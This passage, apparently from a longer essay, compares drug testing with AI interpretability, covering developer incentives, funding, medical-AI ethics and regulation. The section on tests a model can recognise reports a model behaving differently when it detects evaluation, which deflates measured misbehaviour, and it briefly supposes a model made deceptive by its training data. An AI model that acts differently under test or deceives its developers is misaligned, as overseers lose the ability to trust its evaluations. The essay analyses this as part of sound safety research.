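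A probe also explains very little. It might respond to chemistry vocabulary instead of an intention to make a weapon, and it would still look accurate in tests where the two usually occur together. Developers are in much the same position as UCB was with its binding test for epilepsy drugs. The test helped the company choose compounds, although nobody knew how binding stopped a seizure.

### Useful tools or full explanations

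One reading of this evidence is that developers pay for understanding because it saves them money and lowers their risks. A breach can lead to investigations, delayed products and lost customers, and much of this harm falls on the developer. Knowing why the breach happened may help prevent another. On this reading, developers have their own reasons to pay for explanations, so it matters little that users in surveys would pay almost nothing extra for them.

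A more sceptical reading is that developers pay for tools that work but not for any further explanation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both moved away from explaining whole models, and OpenAI asked Goodfire to help with training runs and debugging. The Ai2 project and the probes also fit this reading. In each case, researchers could stop once they had a useful prediction.

The second reading seems closer to what developers are doing in 2026, but they may still value full explanations. Anthropic paid for that research for years before it had much practical use, and gave the difficulty of the task as one reason for cutting back, so it may have wanted a full explanation but decided that it would cost too much. Lindsey's team also still does some basic research on how models think and how training in one situation affects their behaviour in others. If new methods, perhaps with AI doing much of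 the research, made full explanations far cheaper, developers might pursue them again.

Anthropic also has reasons beyond the market to spend on understanding models. Amodei wrote that it would be "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant" of how very powerful AI systems work. Leaders who believe this may fund research that a company concerned only with profit would not. Anthropic is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary developer would pay for, and its spending could fall if investors or competition put more pressure on its budget.

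A full explanation is also hard to keep private. Anthropic has published many of its methods, and competitors can use them for free, just as other drug companies used the discovery of cereblon. A monitor trained on a company's own model is easier to keep private and brings benefits sooner, so a developer that had to justify each project by its return would probably choose the monitor.

### Public and charitable funding

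Governments and charities could pay for research that developers don't do, but their programmes are fairly small. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation awarded $9 million to a project led by Northeastern University that lets academics study the internal computations of large open models on shared computers, which few university departments could afford themselves. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, planned in early 2025 to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety, with interpretability as one of many areas. Later that year the UK government's AI Security Institute and its partners launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, which also covers much more than interpretability.

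Developers do not usually publish what they spend on interpretability, so an exact comparison is impossible. But a team of 50 researchers, at $1 million each a year including computing, would cost a company $50 million in one year, more than any of the three programmes above. Those programmes also have to support many laboratories, and some of their grants last for several years.

Academics need access to closed models as well as money. The National Science Foundation's project gives them access to open models, but many of the incidents that Lindsey's team investigates involve closed ones. University researchers could discover a general method on an open model and publish it, as Handa's group did with the target of thalidomide. But they would need access from Anthropic or OpenAI to find out whether the method explains a breach by Claude or GPT-6.

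## Where drugs and AI models differ

Several writers have argued that people can rely on AI models nobody understands, just as they rely on drugs with unknown mechanisms. If these writers are right, customers have little reason to pay for interpretability, because good test results should be enough.

### The argument from drugs to AI

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known version of the argument in 2019, writing about AI systems that help doctors make decisions. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and psychiatrists still cannot say for certain why lithium steadies mood. London argues that they were right to use both drugs because the drugs worked. He thinks doctors should likewise use an AI system that has proved more accurate than the alternatives, even if nobody can explain its answers. More patients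 will be misdiagnosed if doctors use a less accurate system, and London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".

London adds that explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because of a mistaken theory about how the cancer returned, until a trial corrected it. Researchers also expected beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, and it took a trial to show that more of the people who took them developed the disease.

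London would allow doctors to use a system only for tasks on which someone has tested it. One model, built to predict which pneumonia patients would die, rated people with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care and most had survived. London argues that the prediction was correct for patients who got the usual treatment, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs treatment. But testing the model on more of the same hospital records would not have revealed this danger. The researchers noticed it because a simpler model, trained on the same records, had produced a readable rule about asthma.

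The computer scientist Kyunghyun Cho, who also works on drug discovery at Genentech, compares AI with drugs in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), a collection of interviews. Cho notes that a randomised trial can show that a drug works without anyone knowing its mechanism, and thinks developers could test AI systems in the same way. But the trial may be long, and it covers only a particular condition and group of patients. Knowing the mechanism helps researchers predict who else would benefit and what might go wrong, so they can do less testing. On this view, a developer might pay for understanding to sell a product for more uses.

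Both arguments depend on good testing. In *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, Scherer (2017) argues that society can live with unexplained drugs because companies must test them thoroughly before selling them. Scherer goes too far in saying that testing would very likely expose any hidden danger, since terfenadine had been on the US market for four years before doctors recognised its effect on the heart. Aspirin doesn't fit the argument well either, because Bayer began selling it decades before any American law required proof that a drug was safe or effective.

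### Copying the process of drug testing

In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) argue that AI developers should copy the process by which medicine turns a molecule into a treatment. Researchers have to work out the dose, the timing, which patients should take the drug and what result to expect. They also look for the limits beyond which it stops helping. A developer could gather similar information about an AI system, such as who should use it, what data it was trained on, how well it performs for different groups and which decisions it is meant to support. A hospital could then compare its own patients and equipment with those in the tests.

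Ratti and Zuchowski conclude that this process can manage the risks of an opaque model and so makes transparency redundant, but one of their own examples suggests otherwise. In 2020 researchers reported that a model could detect 32 types of cancer from traces of microbes in tumour samples, with 95% to 100% accuracy. Another team showed in 2023 that errors in the data had invalidated the result. Much of the supposedly microbial DNA was probably human. One warning sign was that the model had picked out microbes never before reported in people, including some from extreme environments.

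Ratti and Zuchowski treat this as a failure to check the data and compare the results with existing biology. That is fair, but the critics could make that comparison only because they could see which microbes the model was using. The problem did not show up in the accuracy figures. Ratti and Zuchowski also recommend explanation tools for catching models that rely on irrelevant clues, so their proposal allows for more inspection of a model's inner workings than their conclusion suggests.

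### Doctors who ignore accurate advice

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply to London that a more accurate system doesn't necessarily make patients healthier, because a doctor usually has to act on its advice. They cite research showing that people often reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. People are more likely to do this when they are experts, when they have seen the algorithm make a mistake, or when its workings seem opaque.

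Suppose that doctors alone are right in 80% of cases, an opaque model in 95% and a simpler, readable model in 90%. If doctors follow the opaque model half the time, regardless of whether it is right, they will be right in 87.5% of cases (0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 80). If they follow the readable model 90% of the time, they will be right in 89%. The opaque model gives better results only if doctors follow it more than 60% of the time.

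The reply gives a commercial reason to make models understandable, since a hospital gets little from software that its doctors ignore. Hatherley and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that interpretable models can often match the accuracy of opaque ones. But doctors might follow a model just as readily if its explanation were persuasive but false, and Hatherley and colleagues warn that explanations generated after the fact only approximate what a model did. The problem of doctors ignoring software also disappears when no doctor has to agree with its output, as with the retinal screening system the FDA authorised in 2018.

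### Reasons that doctors owe patients

In *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, Sparrow and Hatherley (2019) accept that drugs and AI are alike if only medical results count. But they add that medicine also involves relations between people and questions of justice, and that respect for patients requires doctors to be able to give reasons for their treatment decisions.

*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) uses the example of an AI system that recommends removing both breasts from a woman with cancer. Her doctor can tell her that the system is usually right, but not why it recommended this operation over a less drastic one, so they can't properly discuss whether the recommendation suits her. Holm argues that validation may be enough for some medical decisions, but that decisions doctors and patients should make together also require an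 explanation.

An unexplained drug differs from an unexplained recommendation in this way. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium does not know how it works but can still explain why this patient should take it. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, quote another writer who makes this objection. They answer that a doctor can also compare a patient with the people in a model's training data. The comparison would help the doctor judge whether to trust the model, but it would not give the woman in Holm's example a reason for the operation.

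Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, have since called on developers to design medical AI so that practitioners can understand how it reaches its recommendations and question them.

London's case seems strongest for narrow tasks with a clear right answer, such as detecting a disease in a scan. The critics' case is stronger for choices that depend on what a patient values. But patients mostly need medical reasons, and a doctor could often give these from trial results and guidelines without knowing anything about the model's internal computations. The critics therefore make a stronger case for giving patients explanations than for interpretability research.

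### Fixed molecules and changing models

A company can sell the same molecule for decades, and doctors mostly prescribe it for the uses on its label. People's bodies are also similar enough that a drug trial's results often apply in other hospitals. AI results can be more fragile. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during training. At a hospital in Thailand, it could not grade many photographs because the lighting was poor.

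Blackman and Veerapen reply that such failures come from the quality of a model and its training data, and that good records of how developers built the model can reveal them. This approach works better for a model built for one task. People may use a general model both to write software and to ask about chest pain, and no trial can cover everything they will ask.

Developers also replace general models quickly. Amgen's outcome trial of Repatha followed patients for a median of 2.2 years. A developer that released a new model every four months would release six more in that time. A medical system that keeps learning after its release may also perform differently from one month to the next or between hospitals, a problem Hatherley (2023) discusses in a chapter of *Data over dialogue*. In *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, Genin and Grote (2021) welcome more and better trials but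 warn that applying them to AI raises new methodological problems.

Frequent changes to AI models increase the need for understanding, because old test results may not apply to a new model, but they also make each finding less valuable. What researchers learned about PCSK9 in 2003 is still true of patients today, and companies still make money from it. By contrast, Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet in July 2025, about fourteen months after publishing its map of the model's features. A developer therefore has more reason to pay for a method it can reuse on the next model than for a detailed account of the current one.

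### What developers had to prove in 2026

Scherer's argument applies to AI only if developers have to test their models strictly. Medical AI systems often need FDA authorisation, but most general models do not. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and it adds further duties for the most capable models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". A California law covering the largest developers took effect in January 2026. The table compares these rules with those for a new drug in the United States.

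| Requirement | New drug, United States | Most capable general models, EU | Largest developers, California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before sale | FDA approval | None | None |
| Proof that the product works | Controlled trials | None | None |
| Safety testing | Animal and human studies, which the FDA reviews | Developer must test the model and reduce serious risks | Developer must publish its approach and summarise its risk assessments |
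| Serious incidents | Company reports them to the FDA | Developer reports them to the EU's AI Office | Developer reports them to the state |
| How the product works | Label states what is known or admits ignorance | Documents on design and training, but no account of internal computations | None |

These duties are not trivial, and developers do more than the law requires, as OpenAI did when it invited outside assessors to examine its models. But a drug company must convince a regulator before it can sell a new drug, while an AI developer largely decides for itself whether its tests are good enough.

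The comparison with drugs therefore suggests that governments should demand more testing of opaque general models. It does not justify selling them under the rules of 2026. More testing might reduce the need for interpretability, but how much depends on whether the tests can be trusted.

### Tests that a model can recognise

A molecule acts the same way in a trial as it does afterwards. Patients may respond differently, because people who know they are taking a new drug often feel better for that reason alone. Researchers can correct for this with a placebo group.

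With AI, the product itself can behave differently during a test, as Anthropic found with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real situations of some kind, but recognises 80% of tests and never misbehaves in those. The developer will measure a rate of about 0.4%, a fifth of the true one. Running ten times as many tests will make the estimate more precise, but it will still be about a fifth of the true rate.

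More realistic tests would help, but a more capable model may also be better at spotting small signs that a situation is artificial. With interpretability, developers can also suppress the patterns linked to test recognition, as Anthropic did, and see whether the results change. A drug company doesn't need to examine a drug's mechanism to find out whether its trial was fair. Of the differences between drugs and AI, this one gives developers the clearest reason to pay for interpretability, because without it they may not be able to trust the tests they already run.

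### Reading and changing a model's numbers

A model's internal computations should in some ways be much easier to study than a drug. To test whether levetiracetam works through SV2A, UCB had to breed mice with half the normal amount of the protein. A researcher with access to a model can read every number in it, change any of them and run the same input again. The experiment may take seconds, puts no animal or patient at risk, and can be repeated thousands of times.

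People can read a model's numbers without understanding them. Blackman and Veerapen note that a full description of what a model does is technically possible but might be too long and complicated for anyone to follow. Ratti and Zuchowski similarly compare models with drugs, whose mechanisms can involve millions of parts and interactions. Preetum Nakkiran, another contributor to the collection by Goldblum and colleagues, expects that some structures inside models can be understood. But he doubts that anyone will ever write by hand a program that performs nearly as well as the best language models.

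Biologists also have the advantage that all patients belong to one species, so once Handa's group had found cereblon, other laboratories could study the same protein. Two AI models, however, may solve the same problem in different ways, even if they differ only in the random numbers used to start their training.

Cheap experiments should still make developers more willing to pay for explanations of their models. An experiment on a model costs far less than an equivalent one in biology, so a company can try many ideas and drop the ones that fail. If developers don't pay for full explanations despite this low cost, the explanations are probably still very hard to find or not worth much to them.

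### Faults that reach everyone at once

Every terfenadine tablet had the same fault, but people started taking the drug at different times and only some were vulnerable, so doctors could notice the first cases and warn others. An AI developer, however, can give a new model to all its users on the same day.

Suppose a product seriously harms one user in 10,000. If 1,000 patients a month start taking a drug with this fault, about one will be harmed every ten months. If 100 million people start using a model with the same fault, about 10,000 may be harmed before anyone has investigated the first report. An attacker can also look for a fault in a model and exploit it in every copy, which has no real equivalent with drugs.

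A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours, whereas the FDA's warnings about terfenadine could not remove the leftover tablets from people's cupboards. But a quick withdrawal helps little if the harm is immediate or hard to notice, and a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Finding faults before release is therefore worth more to society with AI than with most drugs, but it is worth more to the developer only if the developer bears much of the cost of the harm they cause. Drug companies know from the fenfluramine claims how large that cost can be. Courts have had far less time to decide what AI developers owe people harmed by their models.

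### Who profits from published findings

Patents protect a company's molecules but not published knowledge of a target, as Amgen's dispute over PCSK9 showed. The company that pays for the research gets a head start and perhaps a product, while its competitors share much of the benefit.

AI developers face the same problem with interpretability methods. In May 2024, Anthropic published results from applying sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's activity into features, to Claude 3 Sonnet. OpenAI published similar work on GPT-4 the following month, and Google DeepMind released a large set of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma models in July. Some of this work had begun independently, but all three companies could learn from one another's publications.

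Suppose a new method costs $60 million to develop and would save each of five developers $20 million. Together they would save $100 million, so the research is worth doing. But a developer that paid for it alone and published it would lose $40 million. It could keep the method secret, but its researchers may want to publish and may later move to a competitor. A supplier such as Goodfire could charge all five developers, if they cannot easily copy its work.

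Findings about a particular AI model are less likely to help competitors than findings about a drug target. If OpenAI learns that certain training data made one of its models deceptive, it can fix that model without telling anyone, and a rival with different data may gain little from the details. In medicine, every company's drugs act on the same human body, so a discovery about a target is useful to the whole industry.

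This gives developers another reason to favour debugging their own models over general theory. They also have less time to earn back what they spend. A drug company may have a decade or more of protected sales, while an AI developer may replace an improved model within a year. Some developers publish anyway because they want the industry to be safer or because publishing attracts good researchers, but neither motive depends on customers paying for understanding.

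### How the FDA created a market for evidence

The FDA's history shows how little evidence buyers may demand without a regulator. After Congress began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, the agency reviewed drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone. By 1984 it had dealt with about 3,400 products and found roughly 1,050 ineffective. Doctors had prescribed and patients had paid for these drugs without good evidence that they worked.

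Before the law required trials, individual buyers could do little to get better evidence about a drug. A patient cannot run a trial, and a doctor who paid for one would be giving the results to every other doctor for free. A company with a good drug might have paid for a trial, but its rivals could make equally confident claims without one. The legal requirement made every company that wanted to sell a new drug pay for evidence.

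Congress has also rewarded companies for producing evidence. Since 1997, a company that runs trials in children at the FDA's request can get an extra six months of protection from generic competition, even if the drug turns out not to help children. For a drug that sells $1 billion a year, that protects about $500 million in sales. Patients and insurers pay for this because they wait longer for a cheaper version.

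The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, applied this history to AI in its 2024 report *Lessons from the FDA for AI*. The report argues that AI regulators should learn from how the FDA makes companies produce information, as well as how it keeps unsafe products off the market. Buyers of AI are in much the same position as doctors before 1962, because most cannot examine a model themselves, and if they paid for that knowledge, others could use it too.

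Scherer thought the FDA's model would be neither practical nor effective for AI, and expected courts to push companies into more testing instead. He also warned that expensive tests would favour the largest companies, as they have in the drug industry. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argued in a 2024 paper that it is hard to say exactly what product a regulator would be approving, that nobody knows what all the harms might be, and that several companies may contribute to one system.

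An AI regulator modelled on the FDA would also mainly create demand for test results. The drug laws made companies pay for trials but let them admit that they did not know how a drug worked. An AI regulator that simply asked for "an explanation" might get very little. Zachary Lipton told Goldblum and colleagues that companies often use interpretability methods to placate customers who are uneasy about trusting a model, and a vague rule would encourage more of this.

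The hERG test suggests a more useful approach. Regulators asked companies for a routine measurement of one known danger, rather than a full account of how each drug affects the heart. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to check inside a model for test recognition before relying on its safety results. First, someone would have to pay to make the check reliable, and regulators would need enough access to closed models to confirm that developers had done it properly.
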